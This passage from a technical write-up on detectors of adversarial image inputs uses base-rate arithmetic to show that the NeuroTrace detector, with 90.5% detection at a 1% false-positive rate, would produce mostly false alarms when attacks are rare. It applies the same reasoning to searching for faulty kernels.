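
A detector can pass all these controls and still produce mostly false alarms. In the test by Ben Hmida and Khan, NeuroTrace detected 90.5% of PGD attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose it has the same rates in use, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90.5 |
| Clean images | 999,900 | 9,999 |

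The share of alarms that are real is 90.5 / (90.5 + 9,999), or about 0.9%. Someone who checked every alarm would look at about 111 images for each attack found.

Detecting more attacks hardly helps, since catching all 100 would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean image in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is this good, researchers would need about 33,000 clean test images without a single false alarm, whereas the NeuroTrace test had 200 clean images.

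The same detector would be much more useful where attacks are common. If one input in 100 were an attack, about 48% of alarms would be real. Attacks may be that common when an investigator examines a small set of already suspicious images, but probably not when a company screens every upload.

Some of the false alarms may also be useful because they flag ordinary mistakes. If they included as many of these as in Katzir and Elovici's experiment, roughly a third of NeuroTrace's alarms would point to a wrong answer, although fewer than one in 100 would point to an attack.

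The search for faulty kernels has the same problem. Suppose one of 512 kernels is damaged, and a method flags damaged kernels 90% of the time and healthy ones 5% of the time. On average it will flag about 26 healthy kernels, so only about 3% of the kernels it flags will be damaged. The list could still save time, because an engineer would test about 26 kernels by intervention instead of 512.
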